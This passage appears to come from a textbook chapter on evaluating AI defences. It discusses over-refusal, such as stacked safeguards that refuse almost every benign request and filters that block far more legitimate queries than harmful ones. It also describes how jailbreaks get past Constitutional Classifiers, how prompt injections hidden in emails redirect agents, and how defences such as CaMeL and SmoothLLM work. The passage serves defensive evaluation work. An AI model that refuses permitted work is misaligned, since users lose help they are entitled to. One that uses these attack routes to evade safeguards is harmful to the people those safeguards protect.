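The most important missing entry is the matched vanilla model, a WideResNet-94-16 that someone would have to train in the ordinary way on the same real and synthetic images. The row for the network without MeanSparse is also essential, because the model looks like an improvement on earlier work if that row is left out.

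Robust accuracy is less precise when the test set is small. Reznik and colleagues use 1,000 ImageNet images, so a robust accuracy of 62.3% has a margin of error of about 3 points. RobustBench's documentation lists 59.56% for a robust Swin-L, and chance alone could explain most of the difference.

### Questions for a reviewer

- Do the clean and robust accuracy come from the same trained network and the same test images?
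- How would a constant classifier score on the headline metric?
- What clean accuracy does the same network reach without the defence, and did its training use the same data?
- If the vanilla reference is a different network, would a stronger or weaker one change the conclusion?
- Did anyone design an attack for this particular defence, and does the headline figure use the lowest result?
- If the defence may reject inputs, how many clean inputs does it reject?
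- What share of inputs would attackers have to alter before the defence reduced the total cost of errors, and is that share realistic?

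## Checking refusal-based safeguards of language models

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer anyway. Papers on defences against jailbreaks usually report the attack success rate, which here means the share of attacks that get a harmful answer. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is as useless as a classifier that always gives the same label.

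The counterpart of robust accuracy is resistance, the share of harmful attempts that fail. Clean accuracy has two counterparts, because a safeguard can refuse legitimate requests, which the false refusal rate F measures, or worsen the answers it allows, which lowers the share q that are correct. The share of legitimate requests that get a correct answer is (1 − F)q, which is 72% when F is 10% and q is 80%.

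Three simple systems show why a report needs all three numbers:

| System | Attack success rate | False refusal rate | Quality of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | undefined |
| Answers everything with nonsense | 0% | 0% | worthless |
| Answers everything competently | up to 100% | 0% | good |

The false refusal rate exposes the first system, but only answer quality exposes the second.

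A model that refuses every prompt has perfect resistance even though it answers no legitimate request, because resistance and false refusals are measured on separate sets of prompts. An image classifier gains less by always predicting the same class, since its robust accuracy is still low when the classes are balanced. In this respect, a safeguard is more like the detectors discussed earlier, with resistance corresponding to the true positive rate and false refusals to the false positive rate.

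### Where the comparison with image classifiers fails

Unlike an attacker on CIFAR-10, who has a fixed perturbation budget, an attacker on a language model can write any text, in any language, over many turns of conversation. Because no set of allowed inputs is defined around a harmful request, a resistance figure covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

The line between harmful and benign is also disputed. The same chemistry question can come from a student or a poisoner, so it may not have one correct label, as a photograph of a cat does. For this reason, some benchmarks label part of their test prompts "controversial".

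Finally, an answer may contain all of the dangerous detail, half of it or none, so researchers have to choose how much counts as a successful attack. In one large test of a safeguard, the attacks in nine reports got answers to more than six of ten forbidden questions when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report's attacks got more than five. An attack success rate therefore needs to be reported with its threshold, just as robust accuracy needs to be reported with the attack budget.

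### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

That test was of Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how it works:

1. The developers write a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.
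2. A language model generates example requests and answers for each category. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. The developers train two classifiers on these examples and on ordinary harmless text. One reads the user's request. The other scores the answer as the model produces it and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

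A lower threshold blocks more jailbreaks but also more harmless conversations. The 2025 work used several versions with very different thresholds and training, and the best-known robustness result comes from the strictest version.

For that result, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports contained one, even at the half-detail threshold. One report had seemed to, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

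The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate that Sharma and colleagues call impractically high. People therefore spent thousands of hours attacking a system that was too restrictive to deploy.

The researchers then widened the list of harmless categories, added training data and reset the thresholds. A version for the same weapons topics refused about 1.74% of traffic. Another version, for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. Automated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against this version. When the paper appeared, no human red team, meaning people who attack a system to test it, had targeted either version.

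The paper's abstract gives the red-teaming result, the 0.38% and the 23.7% within a few sentences. It describes the system that the red team attacked as "early", but a reader who misses that word would think all three results came from the same system.

Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week. According to its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic judged borderline. The announcement gives no false refusal rate for the classifiers in the demonstration, so a reader can't tell how often they blocked legitimate requests.

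| Version | Human attacks | Outcome | Refused traffic | Added compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, early 2025 | about 4,720 hours | no universal jailbreak | about 44% | high, no figure given |
| Improved, same topics | none aimed at it | automated replay only | about 1.74% | no figure given |
| Improved, chemical weapons | none in the paper | 4.4% of automated attacks succeed | +0.38 points | 23.7% |
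| Public demonstration | about 3,700 hours | one universal jailbreak | not published | not published |
| Production system, 2026 | about 1,736 hours | no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | about 1% |

The 0.38-point increase is also uncertain. It was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. It could still matter at scale, because the same increase would mean 3,800 extra refusals in a million conversations.

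#### Whether partial jailbreaks should count

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, objected on his blog to making a universal jailbreak the goal. He argued that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because they were worried about people without expertise, who would need reliable help with many steps in a row. Their most successful participant got six of the ten questions answered in full detail across all reports. Suppose an attacker has the same 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process that needs ten of them. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

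The calculation depends heavily on the steps being independent. An attacker who fails at one step can try again with a different jailbreak, and someone with training may need help with only one step. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for attackers who already know most of the process. Reporting the whole distribution of questions answered, as Sharma and colleagues also do, serves both purposes.

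### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first looked for weaknesses in the earlier design. The old output classifier read only the answer, so attackers could get the model to write a disguised answer that made sense only alongside the request. The new "exchange" classifier reads the request and the answer together.

The production system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations and needs very little computation. It screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the system then acts on a weighted average of the two scores. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal. Only about one in 110 of the exchanges that reach the second stage ends in a refusal.

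The researchers compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The compute column shows values relative to the last-generation system, which is set to 100.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Refused traffic | Relative compute |
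|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The robustness result and the low refusal rate come from the same system, unlike in 2025. The red team attacked the production design for about 1,736 hours, and the 0.05% refusal rate comes from running that design on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

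The evidence that it is more robust than its predecessors is weaker. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the last generation's rate, which is better evidence for the exchange design as a whole. The organisers also changed the campaign for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward and giving participants sample questions with grading rubrics. These changes probably made attacks easier to find, so they don't explain the lower rates.

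The lack of a universal jailbreak calls for similar caution. No participant in the reward programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

#### What the 0.05% counts

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the paper for general readers, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. In the paper, it is the share of all production queries, including harmful ones, that the system flags. The false refusal rate is therefore somewhat lower. But the figure excludes refusals by Claude itself, which would annoy users just as much.

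Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell 87% from the original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% figure, from 2025, came from a different classifier and a small sample, and it counted conversations instead of queries. The drop is 32% when measured against the paper's own last-generation system, which had a rate of 0.073%. The production system refuses slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, and its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

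Sharma and colleagues presented the older figures, 0.38% and 23.7%, as evidence that their system was practical to deploy. But a year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who included several of the same people, wrote that these drawbacks had limited its viability.

#### Reading a system card

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards at release. It may include little about how often a safeguard causes false refusals. For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-tier design, citing OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A low-compute filter looks for the topic of biology, and a stronger classifier examines what the filter flags. Harmless biology questions therefore seem to get extra scrutiny, but readers can't tell from the design how many of them the system refuses.

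A useful disclosure would give the share of legitimate requests that the released version refuses at its released threshold, and identify the source of those requests. It would count refusals by both the model and the filters. If the developer tested an earlier version against human attackers, the disclosure should also include that version's refusal rate on legitimate requests.

### Refusal benchmarks

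Ordinary traffic consists mostly of requests that no safeguard would mistake for an attack, so researchers also test with benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Two collections of such prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench, give much higher false refusal rates than ordinary traffic does, so the figures aren't interchangeable. When Sharma and colleagues set thresholds for the chemical weapons version, they allowed the false refusal rate on OR-Bench to rise by up to 5 points, more than ten times the increase they later measured on real traffic.

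*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports attack success next to both kinds of benign test. Its premise is that a single direction in a model's activations often controls whether the model refuses, so a jailbreak that suppresses that direction gets an answer. The training method finds this direction, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it. It then finds the next direction, blocks both, and repeats this up to ten times. A second term in the loss, with weight λ, keeps the model's behaviour on benign prompts close to the original.

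They tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters against six kinds of jailbreak. The compliance columns below give the share of benign prompts the model did not refuse, for 50 XSTest prompts and 1,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. MT-Bench scores the quality of conversations from 0 to 10. All figures are averages over the five models, calculated from the published results.

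| Defence | Attack success | XSTest compliance | Alpaca compliance | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 6.6 |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1% | 58.8% | 96.8% | 4.9 |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% | 94.7% | 5.6 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 94.0% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 94.2% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% | 6.3 |

The new fail-closed method and LAT, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its activations, have nearly the same attack success rate, and the difference just misses statistical significance (p = 0.051). But models trained with LAT refuse almost 39% of the benign XSTest prompts on average, compared with about 20% for the fail-closed method. The most extreme case is LAT on Llama2-7B, which has an attack success rate of 1.3% but answered only five of the 50 benign prompts (10%).

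Coalson and Hong summarise their method's compliance as 88.5%. This figure gives XSTest and Alpaca equal weight and hides a rise in false refusals on XSTest, from 7.6% without a defence to 20.4% with theirs. They also trained on 200 other XSTest prompts, which may have given their method an advantage over baselines that weren't trained on them. With only 50 test prompts per model, a single compliance rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

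The weight λ has much the same role as β in TRADES, but in the opposite direction. On Gemma2-2B, λ = 0 gave an attack success rate of 0.1% and compliance of 40.8%. With λ = 2, attack success was 1.8% and compliance 94.5%. Choosing λ by attack success alone would have selected the λ = 0 model, which refuses more than half of benign prompts.

### Worse answers without refusals

A model can have a low false refusal rate and still give much worse answers after safety training. In Coalson and Hong's results, augmented refusal training raised the share of XSTest prompts that Qwen2.5-14B answered from 94% to 98%. Measured by refusals alone, this is an improvement, but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.0 to 4.8.

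Mai, Hong and colleagues, in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025), built a benchmark that separately tests usefulness, safety and false refusals. They applied seven defences to seven models from the LLaMA, Mistral and GPT families. The defences include filtering the prompt, changing it and training the model further.

- **Usefulness:** 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of 57 subjects. The model has to give the right answer in the requested format.
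- **Safety:** 520 harmful requests, from which six jailbreak methods produced about 3,000 attack prompts.
- **False refusals:** 500 prompts that only seem harmful, half with the label "harmless" and half with the label "controversial".

In the worst case, usefulness fell by 29%. One example is an exam question about a "nop sled", a standard topic in computer security. LLaMA answered it correctly without a defence, but refused with one, calling the question potentially harmful. This error lowers the usefulness score and also counts as a false refusal, so the two tests overlap and a report shouldn't add their losses together.

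Mai and colleagues also combine the three tests into a single index, and further training of the model scores highest on it. Like the single scores for image classifiers, this index depends on how many lost answers a blocked attack is considered worth, and a hospital and a games company would choose different weights. The half of the false refusal test labelled "controversial" also needs separate reporting, since some developers would want those refusals.

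### Stacking safeguards

Developers often put several safeguards around one model, hoping each will catch what the others miss. Any one of them can block a request, so false refusals also accumulate. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured both effects for a stack of seven safeguards.

They protected Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safeguards, and attacked it with a genetic search that recombines framing sentences around 100 harmful requests. They then sent the protected model 100 benign requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, and 400 from OR-Bench. The table counts every benign request that got no answer, whether a filter or the model refused it.

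| Safeguard | Attack success | False refusals, matched prompts | False refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% | 86% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 26% | 25% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 20% | 31% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| All seven together | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |

The prompt that encourages refusal does not change attack success, but it makes the model wrongly refuse most OR-Bench prompts. The guard model, a separate network that classifies requests and answers, accounts for nearly all of the stack's reduction in attack success. Adding the other six safeguards lowers attack success by less than a point, too little to distinguish from chance, and raises false refusals on the matched prompts from 26% to 83%.

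On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the full stack was indistinguishable in this test from the trivial defence of refusing every prompt. It stopped all 300 attacks, but it also refused all 100 matched benign prompts and all 400 prompts from OR-Bench. Most of these refusals came from Llama-2 itself, which refused 50% of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts without any safeguard.

False refusals have to be measured on the assembled system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards in the Vicuna stack one at a time, 60 of the 100 matched prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. The assembled stack refused those 60 and 23 more that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, and these changes can combine to cause new refusals.

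A threshold set on one kind of benign text may also fail on another. The middle-layer probe was set to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the matched benign prompts. A 1% false positive rate on calibration text is a poor guide to the rate in deployment unless that text resembles what users will send.

#### A second attacker

The guard model's 3% attack success rate depended on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with a language model that reads the target's replies and rewrites its own prompts. This attacker succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, with about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

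They point out that 81% of the attempts still failed, but 78% also failed with no safeguard at all. Against this attacker, the guard model lowered attack success only from 22% to 19%, and it refused 26% to 35% of the benign prompts. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard, because in the main experiment the searches against a safeguard started from prompts that already worked on the undefended model. Even so, attack success needs to be compared with the undefended model's, just as clean accuracy does.

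Block rates can mislead for the same reason. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway.

### One million requests

When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a small false refusal rate can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 95 of them. If its false refusal rate is 0.4%, it also blocks about 4,000 legitimate requests.

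Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the filter stops, and F the false refusal rate. The share of refusals that are justified is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)F}$$

With these numbers it is 95/4,095, or 2.3%. The table keeps t at 95%, which is only an assumption, and varies F. All the values of F except 0.4% come from versions of Constitutional Classifiers.

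| False refusal rate | Legitimate requests blocked | Blocked per harmful request stopped | Justified share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 439,956 | 4,631 | 0.02% |
| 1.74% | 17,398 | 183 | 0.5% |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 42 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 5 | 16% |

As in the malware example, overall accuracy doesn't help us choose between these, because a filter that blocks nothing would be 99.99% accurate. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as with the break-even attack rates for image classifiers.

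The case for accepting 4,000 false refusals is that a chemical or biological attack would do far more harm. If a false refusal wastes $10 of someone's time and an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the filter pays for itself when more than one in 24 million of the harmful answers it stops would have led to an attack. A mass poisoning is also irreversible, while most of the 4,000 people can rephrase their question or look elsewhere.

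One objection is that, with the same costs, this argument would justify even the prototype that refused 44% of traffic if one in 216,000 of the answers it stopped would have led to an attack. High stakes are a reason to have a filter, but they don't justify a particular false refusal rate. Raising that rate from 0.05% to 0.4% adds 3,500 false refusals per million requests, and only the additional harmful requests that the stricter filter stops can justify them.

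The calculation also assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. Some will keep trying until an attempt gets through, and others may find the information elsewhere or switch to an unguarded model. Each of these reduces the benefit of a refusal without reducing its drawbacks.

False refusals also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. If all 4,000 false refusals fell on 10,000 legitimate chemistry questions, chemists would have 40% of their questions refused, and the average would still be 0.4%. Some of those chemists may work on detecting poisons or treating their victims. A report on a filter for a particular subject should therefore give the false refusal rate among people who work in that subject.

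On balance, the case for a low but non-zero false refusal rate is good for the few topics where one successful request could kill many people. It is much weaker for ordinary misuse, where a success does limited damage and the billion-to-one ratio of harms no longer applies. Developers also have alternatives to refusing more requests. Anthropic suggests looking more closely at users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, which places less burden on someone who triggers a filter once by accident.

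### Whether the attacker got anything useful

Claims about attacks need a separate check. If any answer other than a refusal counts as a successful jailbreak, an attack that makes the model answer every request with confident nonsense scores 100%. This is the opposite error to crediting a defence for refusing everything.

Jailbreaks often make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, but only 32.3% and 49% under the two attacks, which split up the request and disguise the answer. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the first attack left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. An attacker who relied on the first would get many wrong answers and, without expertise, might not recognise them.

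They describe this as consistent with two earlier papers, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* by Souly and colleagues (2024) and *The Jailbreak Tax* by Nikolić and colleagues (2025). The jailbreak tax is the ability a model loses when an attack gets past its safeguards. Its size varies between attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's ability less. A defender therefore can't rely on the tax for protection.

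Measuring usefulness also introduces errors. Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with a rubric, a list of details that an unguarded model's answer would contain. Some participants learned to exploit this by rewording a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, and others by drawing out answers so long that they matched many rubric items. When the researchers replayed a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded, probably because so many no longer asked for anything harmful. The classifiers' 0.5% success rate on the same sample should therefore be compared with 16% rather than 100%.

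Graders can also undercount harmful answers. In the layered-safeguards study, one of the researchers labelled 618 answers by hand without seeing the automated grader's labels and judged 494 of them harmful, while the grader labelled 402 harmful. The sample deliberately included the answers that were hardest to grade automatically, so the gap would probably be smaller overall. It is still large enough to change the order of two safeguards whose attack success rates differ by a few percentage points.

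## Checking certified filters and prompt-injection defences

A certified prompt filter comes with a proof that every attack of a certain kind fails, including untried ones. But the proof covers only harmful prompts, so it can hold even for a filter that also blocks every harmless prompt. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A defence can stop most of these attacks and still make the model worse at its ordinary work, even when the model rarely refuses.

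### A filter with a guarantee

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built a procedure called erase-and-check around an ordinary safety filter, a model that labels each prompt harmful or safe. It defends against attacks that add tokens to a harmful prompt so that the filter no longer recognises it. The simplest version assumes that the added tokens come at the end:

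1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, repeating this until d tokens are gone.
3. Flag the prompt as harmful if the filter flagged any of these d + 1 versions.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds a string of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then P itself, so erase-and-check flags the prompt whatever the string contains. The share of harmful prompts that the filter flags without an attack is therefore a lower bound on the share erase-and-check flags under any such attack. Calculating this bound doesn't require running an attack.

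The protection is real. On its own, one of the two filters, a small text classifier called DistilBERT, caught every harmful test prompt without an attack and none after an attack that added 20 tokens. But the guarantee covers only additions of up to d tokens, so it doesn't apply if an attacker rewords the request.

The table gives the certified share of harmful prompts and the share of safe prompts that pass, for suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The last two rows follow from the theorem and are not in the paper.

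| Filter | Harmful prompts certified | Safe prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, a general language model | 92% | 97% |
| DistilBERT, trained for the task | 100% | 98% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% |

A filter that flags everything has a perfect certificate for any d, because only harmful prompts count towards the certificate.

The certified share doesn't depend on d either. Someone could lengthen the guarantee by raising d from 20 to 200 and still claim 92%, because the change affects only the results on safe prompts and the running time.

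### Why each check can add false flags

A safe prompt passes only if the filter passes all d + 1 versions of it. If the filter wrongly flags each version with probability f, and its errors are independent, the share of safe prompts flagged is

$$1 - (1-f)^{d+1}$$

With d = 20, this is 2.1% when f is 0.1% and 19% when f is 1%. The versions of a prompt resemble each other, so the filter's errors tend to coincide and the real increase is smaller.

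Broader guarantees need more checks. If the attacker may insert one block of tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try erasing every block of up to d tokens. For a 15-token prompt and d = 12, that takes 115 checks instead of 13. If the attacker may scatter tokens through the prompt, the procedure has to try erasing every subset of up to d tokens, which takes 6,476 checks for a 14-token prompt and d = 6. In that version, DistilBERT needed 28 seconds per prompt.

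Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2 passed fewer safe prompts as the number of checks grew. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of them with inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens, probably because its training data included shortened safe prompts labelled "safe".

Erase-and-check would flag some harmless prompts even if its underlying filter were perfect. Removing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves a request for how to build a bomb. The guarantee requires erase-and-check to flag that harmful request with any short addition, so it must flag the harmless question too. The same problem arises in image classification when a certified ball contains images of another class.

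The safe test prompts were too easy to show how often a filter wrongly flags harmless requests. Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "safe and useful prompts" and got questions about solar energy and Marie Curie, averaging about 15 tokens. DistilBERT's 98.3% accuracy comes from only 120 prompts. It wrongly flagged two of them, and the true rate of false flags could be nearly 6%. Even on these easy prompts, Llama 2 wrongly flagged about 3%, which is 60 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 production classifiers refused.

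A majority vote over the shortened versions, as in randomized smoothing, can certify additions of at most d/2 tokens. Flagging a prompt when any one version is judged harmful certifies additions of up to d tokens. Kumar and colleagues present this larger guarantee as an advantage, which it is for harmful prompts. But their comparison uses 50 harmful prompts and no safe ones, so it doesn't measure how often each method wrongly flags safe prompts. A majority vote should do so less often, because one mistake can't decide the result.

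### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to the model's answers. The defence makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each and gets an answer to every copy. A judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the system returns an answer from the majority. This works against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters.

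The paper names two trivial defences: never returning any output and setting q to 100%. At moderate settings, SmoothLLM is much better than either. With more than six copies, it lowered the success rate of one automated attack on Vicuna from 98% to below 1%.

SmoothLLM adds random typing errors to ordinary users' prompts before the model answers them. With q = 5 and N = 20, it lowered accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2. Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50%, and the models lost between a fifth and a quarter of their advantage over guessing. Counting refusals would not show this loss.

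These accuracy figures and the attack result above seem to come from different systems. The attack result is for "swap" changes, which alter scattered characters. The PIQA figures illustrate "patch" changes, which alter a run of adjacent characters. Patch changes do less damage to ordinary answers but also protect less. With two copies and q = 10, the attack on Vicuna succeeded 39.8% of the time with patch changes and 13.9% with swap changes.

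Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that they say is similarly robust and keeps full performance on an instruction-following test. It returns the answer to the original prompt unless all N answers are harmful. The rule as printed can't explain the robustness, because the system would return a harmful answer whenever an attack worked on the original prompt but failed on the altered copies. Anyone who wants to use the variant should first check how the code implements it.

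SmoothLLM also has a guarantee, but it depends on the assumption that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the added string change. If each altered copy then has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, a vote over ten copies defeats it 99.4% of the time. The assumption is doubtful for attacks in ordinary language, which can survive a few typing errors. Against one such attack, PAIR, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

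*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) tries to reduce the loss in ordinary performance by altering prompts in ways that preserve their meaning. It claims a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance than the other defences it tested.

### Three numbers for an agent

Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. A user might ask an agent to summarise an inbox where one email contains an instruction to forward a security code.

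Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Pairing each task with every attacker's goal in its setting gives 629 test cases. Ordinary code checks the outcome, for example whether money has left an account, because an injection could also fool a language model acting as judge. The benchmark reports three numbers:

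- **Benign utility:** the share of user tasks that the agent solves without an attack.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of test cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate:** the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The table gives results for four agents without any added defence. The last row, which is not in the paper, is a trivial agent.

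| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Command R+ has the lowest attack success of the four real agents, but it also fails three quarters of the user's tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a weak agent often fails at the attacker's task even when it tries. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus have nearly the same utility under attack, but attacks succeed four times as often against GPT-4o, so utility under attack is not enough on its own either.

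According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also tests whether an agent can do the attacker's task when the user asks for it directly. If the agent is too weak to do the task even then, a failed attack isn't evidence that the agent resisted it.

Defences with similar attack success rates can differ widely in utility, as two defences for GPT-4o show. A detector from the company ProtectAI reads every tool's output and stops the agent if it finds an injection. A tool filter makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside material, so an agent that has to summarise emails has no tool for sending them. Both lowered attack success from 48% to about 8%, but utility under attack was 56% with the tool filter and 21% with the detector.

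The detector causes tasks to fail in two ways. It gives false alarms, which also lowered benign utility. It also abandons the user's task even when it correctly detects an attack, so an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working would succeed.

The tool filter can't stop an attack that needs only the tools required for the user's task, which is true of 17% of the test cases. It also fails if the agent has to read something before it can select its tools.

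The figures are less precise than they look. The paper gives GPT-4o's benign utility a margin of error of 3.6 points, which treats the 629 cases as independent. Those cases contain only 97 different tasks, and a margin calculated from 97 would be about 9 points. Later versions of the benchmark have more than 900 cases, so results from different versions may not be comparable.

AgentDojo scores can also overstate how well a defence works if it teaches an agent to ignore every instruction it reads. Real documents often contain instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, such as the steps for installing a program. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties.

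### A guarantee from the design of the agent

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and others, tries to prevent harmful actions even when the model can't recognise an injection. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the outside material. It can extract information but can't use tools.
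3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call.

Text hidden in an email can't change the plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives the email. The text can still change a value, such as the address the agent will send a file to, and the records and policies are meant to prevent that.

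A policy that denies every tool call would guarantee security, but the agent would be useless. Realistic policies can also block legitimate work. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a private report to the address in a colleague's email. A policy against sending private files to addresses taken from emails would stop an attacker who has altered the address, but it would also block this task. Requests such as "do what this email asks" are also difficult, because the privileged model has to write the plan without reading the email.

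A claim about CaMeL should give the share of tasks a model solves with CaMeL's policies on and the share the same model solves without them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance", but gives neither share. Readers can't tell from that phrase whether the model fails one more task in a hundred with the policies on, or one more in ten.

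Isolation also fails to stop some attacks because they need no forbidden action. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, text in a hotel's listing might lead the model to choose that hotel. Debenedetti and colleagues noted this weakness in 2024 for designs that separate planning from reading.

### Defences that react to position and single words

Other defences train the model itself to resist injections. StruQ marks the instructions and the data in a prompt separately, and trains the model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of good and bad responses to injections. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, argue that models trained this way learn what attacks in the training data look like instead of what makes them harmful. They accept that the defences reject most attacks on standard benchmarks, but their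 results include no attack success rates, so the study measures only one side of the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

Each prompt in the main experiment combined two unrelated harmless questions. A response counted as a refusal if no answer could be extracted from it, even if it was only garbled or unfinished. The table shows results for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

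| Model | Defence | Accuracy, first question | No answer, first question | Accuracy, second question | No answer, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 68.0% | 0.5% | 62.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 60.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 55.0% | 3.5% | 29.5% | 34.0% |
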